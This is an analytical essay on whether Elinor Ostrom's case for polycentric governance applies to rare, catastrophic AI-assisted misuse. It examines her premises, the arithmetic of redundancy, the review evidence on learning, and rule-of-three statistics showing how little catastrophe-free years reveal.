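# Polycentric learning when failures are rare and catastrophic

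## What polycentric governance is and what makes a misuse catastrophe different

Polycentric governance is rule-making by several formally independent bodies that take account of one another, often at different scales. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, argued that such bodies can govern better than one central authority because each tries its own rules, sees what happens and copies what works. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), discusses her cases, which included groundwater basins, irrigation systems, forests and city police. In each case, people could observe the results of a rule. It is much less clear that her argument applies to a catastrophe that people cause deliberately with the help of artificial intelligence, and that may happen once or never.

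The argument is strongest for a case like a fishing village, where boats land a catch every week. If the village shortens its season or bans a kind of net, the fishers learn within a few years whether the fish are coming back, and the next village can find out by asking. Ten villages with ten different rules land 520 weekly catches a year. By contrast, a body whose job is to stop someone from using an AI system to make and release a pathogen may see no attack for thirty years, whether it does the job well or badly. Its neighbours may see none either, whatever rules they chose. If an attack does come, many of the people it kills will have lived under rules set by other bodies.

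### Many centres that take account of one another

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "polycentric" in 1951 for an order that arises when many independent people adjust to one another under shared rules, with nobody in command of the whole. Ten years later, *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) applied it to American cities. (This Ostrom is Vincent, Elinor's husband and colleague.) Reformers of the time saw chaos in the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of places like Los Angeles, and wanted to merge them into a single metropolitan government, which the paper discusses under the name "Gargantua". The paper argues that nobody should call the existing arrangement dysfunctional before studying how it works.

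Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren define a polycentric arrangement as having "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". This is a matter of legal authority, which anyone can check by reading charters and statutes. They call the arrangement a system only to the extent that the centres compete, sign contracts and cooperate, or take their disputes to a common mechanism such as a court. Finding out whether the centres do these things requires observing how they behave in each case.

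Water in southern California was their most detailed example. Several cities pumped from the same underground basins and took their conflicting claims to the state courts, whose rulings became much of the region's water policy. Los Angeles built the first big aqueduct alone, then used the water to press its neighbours to accept annexation. The neighbours resisted strongly enough to block further projects that lacked their consent. A coalition of cities and a new joint agency, the Metropolitan Water District, therefore built the next aqueduct, from the Colorado River. The cities kept their own governments, but each had to consider what the others would accept.

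Whether an arrangement is polycentric depends on how its governing bodies coordinate, not just on how many there are. Blomquist and Schröder's *Seeing Polycentrically* describes a spectrum from polycentric governance to uncoordinated fragmentation, with real cases lying somewhere along it. Overlap alone is not a sign of fragmentation, since a second body that does the same work can step in when the first one fails. An arrangement becomes fragmented when its bodies ignore one another. Suppose two AI developers each block requests for help with pathogens, but neither tells the other which tricks have got past its filters. Even if both have excellent rules, they are fragmented on this point, and neither can learn from the other's mistakes.

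In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) calls a system monocentric when a single office has the final say over making, enforcing and changing the rules. In the extreme case, a superior can order one subordinate to destroy another. In a polycentric system, many bodies hold limited authority and none has the last word on everything. A company with safety teams in London and San Francisco may look polycentric, but it is monocentric if its chief executive can overrule both teams. Mixtures are common. A mostly monocentric state, for example, may leave some matters to bodies it does not command.

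In the 1972 paper, Vincent Ostrom also conceded that in the earlier article he and his colleagues had neglected the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to one another. He allowed business firms and nation-states, as well as public agencies, as units of analysis. This matters for AI because private companies write many of the rules that apply in practice. In this wider sense, a centre is any body that sets and enforces its own rules.

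Polycentric government is not necessarily good government. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should require effective coordination, as Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*. The 1961 wording leaves performance out, and following it is practical because if a system counted as polycentric only when it worked well, nobody could ask whether polycentric systems work well. Vincent Ostrom made efficiency depend on three conditions: the units must match the scale of the effects they govern, arrange joint work where it benefits them, and have some way of settling conflicts. Pasadena, another example from the 1961 article, failed the condition on scale. No city ordinance could cure its severe smog, because the smog extended across southern California. Control moved to the counties, and then increasingly to the state.

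Several kinds of centre now limit the misuse of AI. Developers decide which requests their models refuse and who may use the strongest versions, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they have committed themselves to developing, checking and sharing safeguards. National testing institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain, choose and run their own tests on models, but most cannot stop a release. Some US states and the European Union pass laws that bind developers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA decide which orders to fill and which customers to check. These centres are formally separate but may be less independent in practice. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes President Trump's attempts to keep individual states from regulating AI, and the European Union's retreat under industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. No single court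 has jurisdiction over all the centres, whereas the Californian courts had jurisdiction over the cities and their wells.

### Harm that people intend

A misuse catastrophe is mass harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system, such as a large biological or cyber attack. This excludes accidents, which can be just as deadly, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory because of an error in a protocol that an AI system wrote. The definition also excludes harm from AI systems that act without authorisation, as when a software agent breaks into a computer that no one told it to attack. In that case, the operators would stop the system if they knew what it was doing.

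Developers make similar distinctions. OpenAI's proposal for a US federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), lists cyber offence and biological misuse separately from autonomy and alignment. The field uses those last two headings to discuss systems that act on their own or fail to do what people intend. The Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower case, in which malicious actors misuse AI systems they have legitimate access to. Someone who steals a model or downloads a published one can also cause a misuse catastrophe.

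The boundaries of this category are not exact. There is no agreed threshold of deaths or dollar losses for "mass harm". Misuse can also overlap with unintended AI behaviour. For example, an attacker might direct an AI agent at one hospital, and the agent might shut down forty. The case starts as misuse because the attacker intended harm, but much of the damage came from behaviour he did not order, so a rule against malicious customers would have addressed only part of it.

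Intention matters for more than classification because an attacker, unlike smog, can look for the place with the weakest rules. A person who wants to build a weapon can try one developer, get a refusal and go on to the next, so a clean record at the strictest centre may mean only that the attacker went elsewhere. Fish stocks can be hard to count, but an attacker also has every reason to hide his preparations.

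### Rare and catastrophic are different objections

For Ostrom's argument, "rare" and "catastrophic" are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. A failure is rare if it seldom or never appears in the period for which anyone has records. It may still be likely next year, since both the AI systems and the people who might misuse them change. A failure is catastrophic if a single occurrence does unacceptable damage and that damage reaches people well beyond the centre whose rules failed.

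| | A community can bear one failure and repair it | One failure is already mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures come often** | A bad fishing rule shrinks a village's catch | Cholera strikes nineteenth-century London |
| **Failures come seldom or never** | A great fire breaks out in one suburb | Someone carries out an AI-assisted biological attack |

The suburb with the great fire has little experience to learn from. Its fire department may go decades without such a fire, and a decade without one is little evidence of whether the department is ready. But the surrounding towns survive. In the metropolitan areas that Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren studied, local governments had signed mutual-aid contracts to prepare for such fires. Since a great fire could break out anywhere, every town had a similar interest in these contracts. After the fire, the suburb can rebuild under a better code, and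 its neighbours can inspect what burned.

Cholera in London was the reverse. Major epidemics in 1832, 1849, 1854 and 1866 each killed thousands of people, so there was plenty of evidence. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared households supplied by two rival water companies. One company drew its water from a sewage-fouled stretch of the Thames, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Deaths were far more common among the first company's customers. In effect, two centres had followed different rules and an observer had compared the results, much as Ostrom's argument recommends, but the comparison worked because a great many people had died.

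When failures are rare, the centres can try many rules but get little feedback on them. The outcome that would separate the good rules from the bad does not occur, or occurs only once, and a single event is weak evidence for comparing ten sets of rules. Learning can continue after a misuse catastrophe, since in most scenarios short of human extinction somebody survives and can write better rules, but the lesson comes only after the loss that the rules existed to prevent.

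Writers on polycentric governance have met the second problem on a smaller scale. Blomquist and Schröder discuss the "high reliability organisation", one whose product allows almost no error. A drinking-water plant has to treat the water the same way every time, because one lapse could start an epidemic, and its managers change the process only after extensive testing. The people who regulate the level of the lake outside can work within a range and even experiment a little. Blomquist and Schröder suggest that it may therefore make sense to give the two tasks to different centres. This is sensible for water because engineers can measure what comes out of the plant every day and know fairly well what makes it safe. A body that guards against an AI-assisted attack is under the same pressure to avoid error, but it lacks the long record of failures and measurements it would need to know which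 procedure to follow so strictly.

Releasing a model's weights openly can remove the second chance before any attack takes place. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can copy and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if such a model would materially help with catastrophic misuse, and users can remove its safeguards, then waiting for observed misuse may mean acting too late. When customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still change a filter or close an account. The discussion proposes restrictions that track both irreversibility and demonstrated risk, rather than permanent secrecy. One can often judge irreversibility in advance, but demonstrating the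 risk is harder when the event has never happened, so the objection from rarity applies again.

Adding more centres builds up experience faster, but it can also increase the risk of a catastrophe. Ten bodies gather fifty years' worth of experience in five calendar years, and fifty bodies gather it in one. This is a clear benefit if failures stay local, as small fires do. But if any one of the fifty bodies can let through an attack that harms everybody, an attacker also has fifty places to try.

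## Ostrom's argument that many centres learn, and how far the evidence supports it

Elinor Ostrom's case for many centres starts with the difficulty of choosing rules. People who share a fishery, a forest or a canal can choose among so many sets of rules that nobody can work out the best one in advance, so they have to try one and see how well it works.

Ostrom gives the fuller version of the argument in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999). Her shorter *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* (1997) covers much of the same ground and adds a worked example about fisheries. Both concern common-pool resources, such as lakes and pastures, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes for the rest. Garrett Hardin wrote in 1968 that people who share such a resource cannot stop themselves from ruining it. Many policy analysts agreed and concluded that an outside authority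 had to impose rules. Ostrom thought these analysts underestimated both the users and the difficulty of writing good rules.

### Why nobody can calculate the best rules

Ostrom breaks down any situation in which people use a shared resource into seven components: the participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to them, the possible outcomes, the links between actions and outcomes, the information people have, and the payoffs. Rules can change each of these. A village might let only residents fish, appoint a guard, close the spawning ground in May, or fine anyone who fishes there anyway. With just five possible rules for each component, the village could create 5⁷ = 78,125 different situations. (The article prints 75,525, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

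Five is much too low for some components. Field researchers had found at least 25 kinds of rule about who may use a resource, and over 100 about what users may do. Replacing two of the fives with these figures raises the total to about 7.8 million. Even this total leaves out differences between lakes, which can make the same rules work well in one lake and badly in another.

Ostrom therefore treats every change of policy as an experiment with a real chance of failing, even when it copies a neighbour's rules, because the neighbour's lake is different. A single authority tends to experiment on every resource in its territory at once. It can run pilot programmes, but usually to find one set of rules for the whole territory, so a false assumption about how people will react can do damage everywhere.

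The counting argument does not by itself favour many centres over one, because many centres cannot try all the combinations either. A hundred villages that each tried a new set of rules every year would need about 781 years to try all 78,125. Nobody searches blindly, though, and a biologist can rule out a fishing season that falls during spawning without trying it. The arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that anyone will get the rules right the first time. But for many centres to do better than one, they must also find out which of their guesses were good and tell each other, which requires further assumptions.

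### Six premises

Ostrom does not list these assumptions, but her argument needs six of them:

1. Centres try different rules.
2. Results appear often.
3. People can trace results to the rules that produced them.
4. A failure stays with the centre whose rules failed.
5. Centres compare their results and copy what works.
6. The problem stays stable long enough for lessons to hold.

Ostrom says explicitly that centres try different rules, and she sees this simultaneous experimentation by many units as an advantage of local control. In her account, rules vary because people forget an old rule, improvise on the spot, or debate a change and adopt it formally. Migrants also bring rules from elsewhere, and traders see how other communities manage. She compares the process to biological evolution, except that people come up with new rules through reason and persuasion rather than blind variation.

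Ostrom also states that results appear often. Fishers notice when the size and species of their catch change, and trial and error can quickly expose a rule that obviously does not work. She adds that this fails when human action affects the environment only after a long delay. She was thinking of slow ecological damage, which does eventually become visible. Bad rules for preventing misuse may never lead to a catastrophe that exposes them.

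Ostrom more or less assumes that people can trace results to rules. She says that irrigators learn whether a way of sharing water is efficient by comparing their net yields under different rules. But a good harvest may also come from a wet spring. She mentions two habits that help. Communities tend to start with one or two simple rules, which everyone can understand and evaluate, and they learn more if they give each change time to work before making another. Even with both habits, they can still mistake the effect of the weather for the effect of a rule. Ostrom warns that a central authority may get contradictory information that is hard to interpret, and a village with one canal and three harvests has the same problem.

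In the cases that Ostrom and her colleagues had collected, no particular rule had a statistically positive relationship with performance, which shows how hard it is to trace performance to a particular rule. Systems did badly when they had no rule about who could use the resource or what users could do, and when they relied on a single type of rule. Ostrom (1998), in a conference version of *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, uses imaginary fisheries to explain why no rule stood out. In one, the fishers take turns at fixed spots. Another closes its breeding ground and leaves the rest of the water open. Which does better depends on how large the breeding ground is, how quickly young fish spread out from it, and whether the fishers understand the system and try to make it work. This supports her view that rules must suit the place. It also makes copying less useful, because a village that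 hears of its neighbour's success needs to know why the rule worked there before it can tell whether to adopt it.

What Ostrom calls redundancy depends on the premise that failures stay local. She accepts that some communities will choose bad rules and that some will fail entirely. In her argument, this is tolerable because other communities survive. She makes this premise an explicit condition in the fisheries example.

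Ostrom states that centres must compare and copy one another's rules. If villages do not communicate, she writes, each has to learn everything through its own trial and error. Where jurisdictions overlap, news of a successful rule can spread, and she suggests that associations of local groups could spread it faster.

Ostrom says least about stability. She argues that longtime users have fairly accurate mental models of their resource because their living has depended on it, which makes sense only if the resource still behaves roughly as it did. But she also calls the biophysical world ever-changing and warns that a community too attached to its traditions may falter when conditions shift. Her argument can survive change as long as people learn faster than the problem changes. Unlike fish, people who want to misuse an AI system can study the rules and look for ways round them.

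### Three authorities on one coast

Ostrom illustrates redundancy with a row of inshore fisheries along a coast, where any change of policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If one agency governs the whole coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each govern a stretch, each still fails one time in ten, but the chance that all three fail together is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/1,000. The 1997 article misprints this as 1/10², or 1/100, which would be correct for two authorities. The 1998 conference version has the right figure.

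The table shows how many times each outcome is expected in 1,000 rounds of policy change if the three stretches are equal in size.

| Share of the coast that fails | One agency | Three independent authorities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 729 |
| One third | 0 | 243 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 27 |
| All of it | 100 | 1 |

On average, a tenth of the coast fails in both columns. Having three authorities does not prevent failures, and it makes a failure somewhere more common. The benefit is that the failures seldom coincide. When one stretch fails, its residents can look for work next door or buy fish from their neighbours, and someone is still running a working fishery.

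Ostrom points out that nobody can know the true failure rate, and argues that the advantage of having many centres does not depend on it. This is right about the direction of the effect, but its size does depend on the failure rate. At a rate of one in two, the chance of losing the whole coast falls only from 1/2 to 1/8.

The calculation depends on two conditions. The first is that the fisheries are "relatively separable", so that overfishing on one stretch does not empty the others. If one authority's failure could ruin the whole coast, dividing the job among three would raise the risk. The second is that the authorities are "genuinely independent". If half of each authority's failures came from a faulty stock survey that all three use, each would still fail one time in ten, but the chance of all three failing together would be about one in twenty, or fifty times Ostrom's figure.

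Fisheries scientists doubted separability in particular. Ostrom reports their view that protecting a species in one zone makes no sense if it then swims into another where people may catch it. Lobsters range from Newfoundland to the Carolinas, and swordfish from the Caribbean to Iceland, so these scientists wanted uniform rules for the entire American coast. She replies with evidence from Maine, where groups of lobstermen called harbour gangs each defend a territory. She cites researchers who found strong statistical evidence that the territories help to conserve the lobsters, even though the species extends far beyond any of them. So separability is a matter of degree, and people can check it for a given resource. It seems to be high enough for a lobster territory.

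The figure of 1/1,000 describes a single round and doesn't depend on learning. It would be the same if the three authorities never spoke to one another. The learning argument is that each authority's failure rate will fall in later rounds, perhaps from one in ten to one in twenty, as authorities drop the rules that failed and copy the ones that worked. One can accept either argument and reject the other. Three authorities that never share their results still protect the coast from total failure, and three pilot projects under a single agency can produce useful lessons.

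The two arguments can also conflict, because each time one authority copies another, their rules become more alike. If all three adopt the same closed season and it is wrong, they fail together, and the coast faces the same risk as it did under one agency. Good copying may still be worth it because it lowers the chance that any authority fails, but it reduces redundancy. AI developers who share a safeguard face the same trade-off, since each gets a better filter but an attacker who gets past one can get past the others.

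### The limits that Ostrom lists herself

Ostrom lists eight limits of a fully decentralised system, in which local users make all the decisions. Some groups will never organise, and some that do will fail. A local elite may run the system for its own benefit, or a community may exclude people for reasons unrelated to how those people treat the resource. Neighbouring groups may fight over territory for years. The other three limits, which concern stagnation, science and scale, matter more for rare catastrophes.

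Innovation can stagnate where conditions vary a lot. An experiment may have severe and unexpected results, so people keep rules that have worked fairly well and stop innovating long before they find better ones. This is a direct problem for the learning argument, because fear of a bad outcome is enough to stop the experiments, even if that outcome never happens. Such caution may well be sensible for each village, but the villages as a group then stop producing the variety they were supposed to learn from.

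Local groups may also lack scientific knowledge. Fishers know where the fish breed and when they move, but they may have no access to research on how fisheries behave in general. The less users can learn from daily experience, the more this matters. A small state that wants to regulate AI models with dangerous biological abilities has no daily results to learn from, and it may not employ anyone who can judge what such a model makes possible.

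The last limit she describes is scale. A group that controls only part of a large resource cannot exclude outsiders who ignore its rules, so it has no incentive to limit its own use. These users face the same problem of scale that Pasadena faced with smog.

Ostrom would address many of these problems by adding larger units above the local ones, which would remain in place. General-purpose governments can protect people from local tyrants and unfair exclusion, universities and research stations can bring science to many small groups, and when a small system fails, people can turn to a bigger one. In Maine, lobster stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many places had trouble enforcing their rules. The state stepped in, even threatening to close the fishery, and stocks had recovered by the late 1930s. In Washington State, managing salmon was a problem of scale. After a court decision in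 the mid-1970s confirmed that tribes with old treaties had a right to half the fish passing through their usual fishing areas, the state and 21 tribes began to manage the salmon jointly. According to Ostrom, the state's involvement made it safe for each local group to conserve, because the group knew that others were doing the same.

Ostrom offers no specific remedy for stagnation. News of a successful experiment elsewhere might encourage a cautious village, but someone still has to try it first. She also doesn't promise that polycentric systems will find the best rules, and she expects no governance system to do so.

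### Performance is not yet learning

Ostrom's field cases are good evidence that polycentric arrangements can work. A study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that crude systems of mud, rock, timber and sticks had significantly higher crop yields than systems with modern concrete and iron headworks operated by national agencies. Engineers from the Asian Development Bank recommended a large loan for a dam to irrigate Nepal's Chitwan valley. They had overlooked 85 farmer-managed systems already there, and most of the farmers were harvesting three irrigated crops a year. In Maine, lobster yields were growing in the 1990s, and the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water to police 6,800 lobstermen and all the other fisheries.

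But a system can perform well for reasons other than learning. The Nepalese farmers may do better because they know their land, or because they can easily monitor one another. Ostrom lists both as separate advantages of local control. Evidence for the learning claim would be farmers changing a rule after seeing their own or their neighbours' results, and the change then helping. This should be easiest to find where outcomes are frequent. If there is little evidence even there, the argument is weaker for cases where outcomes are rare.

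Baldwin and colleagues reviewed research on this and other supposed benefits of polycentric governance. They collected 302 articles by searching Web of Science for work published between 2006 and 2020 and adding some articles from five leading journals. After they removed book chapters, conference papers, theory and predictive models, 179 empirical articles remained. They read 112 of these in depth, leaving out those that mentioned polycentric governance only as a frame or a recommendation. They had hoped to compare cases systematically by their variables, but too many articles did not define any clearly, so they summarised the findings that each article's authors had emphasised.

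Nearly a dozen of the 112 studies found that polycentric governance gave people opportunities to experiment and learn, one of the more frequent positive findings. Often this meant creating a new body to fill a gap, such as a local association that linked farmers or forest users with the government. At least five studies warned that experimentation is not automatic and depends on links between the people and organisations involved. No study directly tested whether successful adjustments accumulate over the long term and give people more options for solving problems. That part of the theory is the closest to Ostrom's hope that many centres eventually find better rules.

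A dozen out of 112 is not a success rate, because most of the studies did not set out to test for learning, and only 33 stated any explicit hypothesis. On the other hand, a system that has an opportunity to learn may not learn anything true. Scholars also pick cases that interest them, as Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge, so the sample does not show how common learning is among polycentric systems in general.

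A more serious weakness is that most of the studies covered two years or less. In that time, a researcher can watch a village adopt a new rule and perhaps see where it got the idea. It may take longer to find out whether the rule was an improvement, because a fish stock needs several breeding seasons to respond.

The few longer studies are more informative, and they disagree. Baldwin and colleagues describe one that compared the lobster fisheries of Maine and Nova Scotia over time. In Maine, fishers could change the rules based on their experience. In Nova Scotia this feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined. This is probably the closest thing in the review to a test of Ostrom's mechanism, since the catch is similar but people's power to act on results differs. However, the two places differ in other ways too. A study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef found the opposite of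 learning, as small, unintended changes made the governance system less effective over the years.

### What spreads, and what it proves

Climate policy allows another test. Warming is slow and depends on emissions worldwide, but a city or a company can estimate its own emissions every year and compare them with those of others. Ostrom hoped that experts could compare what different places were doing about climate change and identify the best practices.

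Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, reviewed empirical research on efforts to cut emissions. They searched the Scopus database for work since 2015 and found 86 articles. They kept 31 that studied polycentric governance in depth and included empirical work, then dropped three that did not address any of their four topics: the role of the state, the spread of local action, local democratic preferences, and power. Eleven of the remaining 28 compared several cases or sites, and ten examined a single case. Most of the national and local studies took place in Europe, and none covered the global scale.

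The review found plenty of copying among local initiatives, which grow by exchanging know-how with one another and with umbrella organisations. Energetic individuals carry ideas from place to place, and networks such as C40, which links large cities, and the EU Covenant of Mayors help members share what they know. But one study described a tension between learning from other cities' experiments and competing with those cities for investment in "green" jobs. Some local enthusiasts worked largely in isolation, without guidance. And because initiatives have different rules, knowledge that is relevant to one can be incompatible with another, as Ostrom's theory would predict.

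Networks can also reduce the variety on which learning depends. C40 works with philanthropic foundations and international organisations that favour technical, market-based solutions, and one of the studies found that this limits member cities' ability to devise their own strategies. Close contact helps the cities compare and copy policies, but they then have fewer different policies to compare.

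The main gap in the learning argument is that an idea's spread does not show that it is an improvement. An idea can spread because it works, because it is cheap, or because a foundation pays for it. Kellner and colleagues say that more research is needed on how local initiatives interact, reinforce one another and spread, and they ask for studies with more cases. Their review shows that channels for copying exist, but it gives less reason to think that the copied ideas are better than the ones they replace.

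Elke Kellner is an author of both this review and the broader one, and both discuss some of the same studies, including the one on the Great Barrier Reef, so the two are not fully independent evidence. Their agreement that the field has accumulated little general knowledge should still be taken seriously, because scholars who work on polycentric governance wrote both and would have every reason to report more if they had found it.

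### Who learns, and who chooses what to test

In a small fishing village, the people who notice the catch shrinking may also vote on the rules. In larger organisations, different people do these two things. *Knowledge is not power* (Rittelmeyer, Lubell and colleagues, 2025) used quantitative and qualitative data to study who learns when people from different organisations meet in policy forums. It found that executives are less likely to learn than specialised staff, and attributes this to the executives' incentives, resources and position in the system. Specialists learn more as they form communities around particular policy issues. The article calls the resulting gap between those who know and those who decide a feature of all polycentric systems.

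That last claim may be too broad, since Ostrom's fishers and irrigators often set the rules for their own resource. It seems much more plausible for an AI company or a ministry. For such centres to compare and copy, their experts must learn from other centres and their decision-makers must act on the lesson, and either step can fail. The safety engineers at one developer may learn from colleagues elsewhere that a filter does not work. For the purposes of Ostrom's argument, their company has learned this only when an executive agrees to delay a product and replace the filter. Rittelmeyer and colleagues recommend training and institutional arrangements that build trust between decision-makers and experts. That may help when executives do not hear the lesson, but it probably helps less when they hear it and have reasons not to act.

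Before that, someone has to decide what the experiment is for. Voß and Schroth (2018), in *Experimentation*, argue that theorists of polycentric governance unrealistically assume that people freely create new institutions and that feedback from experience then selects the ones that work best for everybody. In practice, somebody first has to reduce a messy situation to something a trial can measure. The trial then produces results in that simplified setting, and its supporters persuade others to reorganise their affairs along the same lines. Powerful groups can influence each step, and people tend to have forgotten the choices behind the set-up by the time the results are published.

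Their main case is the Clean Development Mechanism, which let investors earn tradable credits by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. It grew out of joint implementation, an idea the Netherlands introduced in the late 1980s, which would let one country meet part of its climate commitment by cutting emissions in another. The idea was controversial. Some participants in the debate cared about fairness between rich and poor countries or about technology transfer, while others wanted to lower costs for heavy industry and create a new market.

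While the argument continued, supporters such as Norway, the Netherlands and the World Bank started trials. Electric companies paid for reforestation in Guatemala, and later projects invested in energy efficiency in Mexico. The United States set up a dedicated programme in 1993, and the United Nations endorsed a pilot phase two years later. The economists and engineers who worked on the pilots developed ways to measure the emissions saved per dollar invested. Voß and Schroth point out that these seemingly technical methods rested on the assumption that low cost and private investment mattered most. Working from that assumption, the experts concluded that investors would not put in enough money unless they received credits. The World Bank then used the pilots' methods in a new carbon fund, resistance from developing countries weakened, and in 2001 governments adopted the mechanism.

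People learned from these trials how to estimate a baseline and how to divide the credit for a cut between investor and host. But if the pilots had measured whether host countries gained useful technology, a different design might have looked better. This is a problem for the premise that people can trace results to rules, because they can trace only the results that someone decided to record.

A defender of Ostrom can reply that a central authority also has to choose what to test, and that an industry lobby may find it easier to capture one office than thirty. Voß and Schroth would answer that governments at least operate under constitutional rules and public accountability, which private experimenters can escape. But their warning applies mainly to schemes in which the state withdraws. Ostrom kept courts and general-purpose governments in her system partly to restrain local elites. The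 climate studies that Kellner and colleagues reviewed also give the state an important role in setting targets and in funding and coordinating local action. Voß and Schroth also demand overarching rules about who may run governance experiments and how. This demand is compatible with polycentric governance, which Vincent Ostrom conceded in 1972 needs a general system of rules.

The defender can add that the Clean Development Mechanism is an odd example to use against polycentric learning, since it ended as a single arrangement for the whole world. If more groups had run trials with other aims, governments would have had something to compare it with. This is a fair point if groups with other aims can afford their own trials. One study in the review by Kellner and colleagues found that international climate initiatives had multiplied while their headquarters stayed mainly in North America and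 Europe. Adding centres does not add much variety if the same few organisations decide what all of them measure. Twelve AI developers that run the same test for help with the same pathogens may learn a great deal about that danger but nothing about an attack the test's designers did not think of.

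## What years without a catastrophe can show

Ostrom's argument depends on results appearing often enough for people to tell good rules from bad ones. Suppose twenty AI developers, each with its own rules against misuse, operate for four years without a misuse catastrophe. That record is also a result, since it rules out the possibility that the rules were letting through an attack every month. But one attack every few years would also be terrible, and four years may be too short to rule that out.

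### The rule of three

Doctors have a similar problem when they test a drug and no patient has the side effect they fear. They usually use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If 1,500 patients take the drug and none has the side effect, the upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require this calculation and traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

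The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, low enough that a clean record would be surprising. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For events that can happen at any moment, the chance of t clean years is e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of events a year, and the bound on λ is about 3/t.

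Four clean years are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. If each year had a 47% chance of staying clean, four clean years in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels. At 80% confidence, the bound is 0.4 catastrophes a year, or a 33% chance of at least one in any given year. Lowering the 95% bound to 1% a year would take 300 clean years.

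The bound is not an estimate, so the 53% is not a forecast. Drug companies can make this mistake when they use the rule to decide how common a side effect is. A side effect that no one saw in a small trial may then look more common than it is.

When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Everyone would notice an attack that killed thousands of people, but investigators could wrongly count the year as clean if they mistook a deliberate outbreak for a natural one or never found out that an AI system had helped the attacker.

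### Twenty centres do not make four years longer

The twenty developers have 80 centre-years of experience between them, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/80, or 3.75% per centre-year. Across all twenty centres, that is 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same system-wide bound as before. The bound is unchanged because the evidence is still the same four years in which no attack happened anywhere.

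The relevant figure depends on who a failure harms. If twenty similar towns go four years without a great fire, a resident of one town can use all 80 town-years to judge his own risk, because only a fire in his own town threatens him. With a misuse catastrophe, everyone is exposed to failures at all twenty centres, so the system-wide rate is the relevant one.

Even the lower figure limits only the average risk per developer. One careless developer might account for nearly all the risk, and four years without a catastrophe would not be enough to tell. The 3.75% applies to a particular developer only if we assume that all twenty are alike, but the learning argument depends on their differing. If the number of developers doubled and the risk from each stayed the same, the old record would be consistent with up to 1.5 catastrophes a year in the larger system.

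### How many catastrophes it takes to compare two rules

Polycentric learning also requires centres to find out which rules work better. Suppose half the centres keep an old rule and half adopt a new one that halves the rate of catastrophes. By the usual standard, a trial should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the halving (the power).

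Let μ be the number of catastrophes expected under the old rule during the comparison. The expected number under the new rule is μ/2, so the expected gap is also μ/2. When events are rare and independent, the variance of a count equals its average, so the variance of the gap is μ + μ/2 = 1.5μ. Under the normal approximation, the expected gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations to meet the standard, so 0.5μ = 2.80 × √(1.5μ). Squaring both sides gives (0.5μ)² = 7.85 × 1.5μ, so μ is about 47. About 24 more are expected under the new rule, which makes about 71 in total.

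The formula doesn't include the base rate, which affects how long the comparison takes but not how many catastrophes it needs. If the old rule lets through one catastrophe per hundred centre-years, 47 catastrophes would take about 4,700 centre-years, or about 470 years for the ten centres that follow the old rule.

A more effective rule is easier to detect. The table assumes twenty centres, ten under each rule, and a catastrophe rate of 1% per centre-year under the old rule.

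| Cut in the rate under the new rule | Catastrophes needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 385 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 71 | 470 |
| 75% | 22 | 170 |
| 90% | 12 | 110 |

The normal approximation is rough for the smaller counts, but the case of a perfect rule can be calculated exactly. If the new rule prevented every catastrophe, all of them would happen under the old one. Five catastrophes would not meet the 5% standard, because if the rules were equally safe, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of all five happening under the same rule. Six would be enough, and at this rate they would take about 60 years.

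A trial can provide strong evidence even when one group had no events. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* criticises researchers who dismiss such trials, since a moderate number of events in the other group would clearly show that the treatment protects people. But when neither group has any events, the ratio of the two rates is zero divided by zero. Centres that have never had a catastrophe are in this position, and adopting more varied rules does not help them.

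The figure of 71 also holds only if attackers are equally likely to approach either group of centres. If every attacker whom a strict developer refused then went to a lax one, the strict rule would look perfect even though it had prevented no catastrophes.

One can fairly object that a disaster gives people more to learn from than one more event to count. *Experiencing the Improbable*, an article on organisational learning, distinguishes between treating rare events as frequencies to estimate and treating them as occasions for working out what a particular event means. Investigators who reconstruct an attack may find the exact request that got past a filter, and every developer can then block it without waiting for seventy more attacks. But they still would not know how often attackers would have found that weakness, or whether the filter as a whole is better than a rival's.

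### How far belief can move

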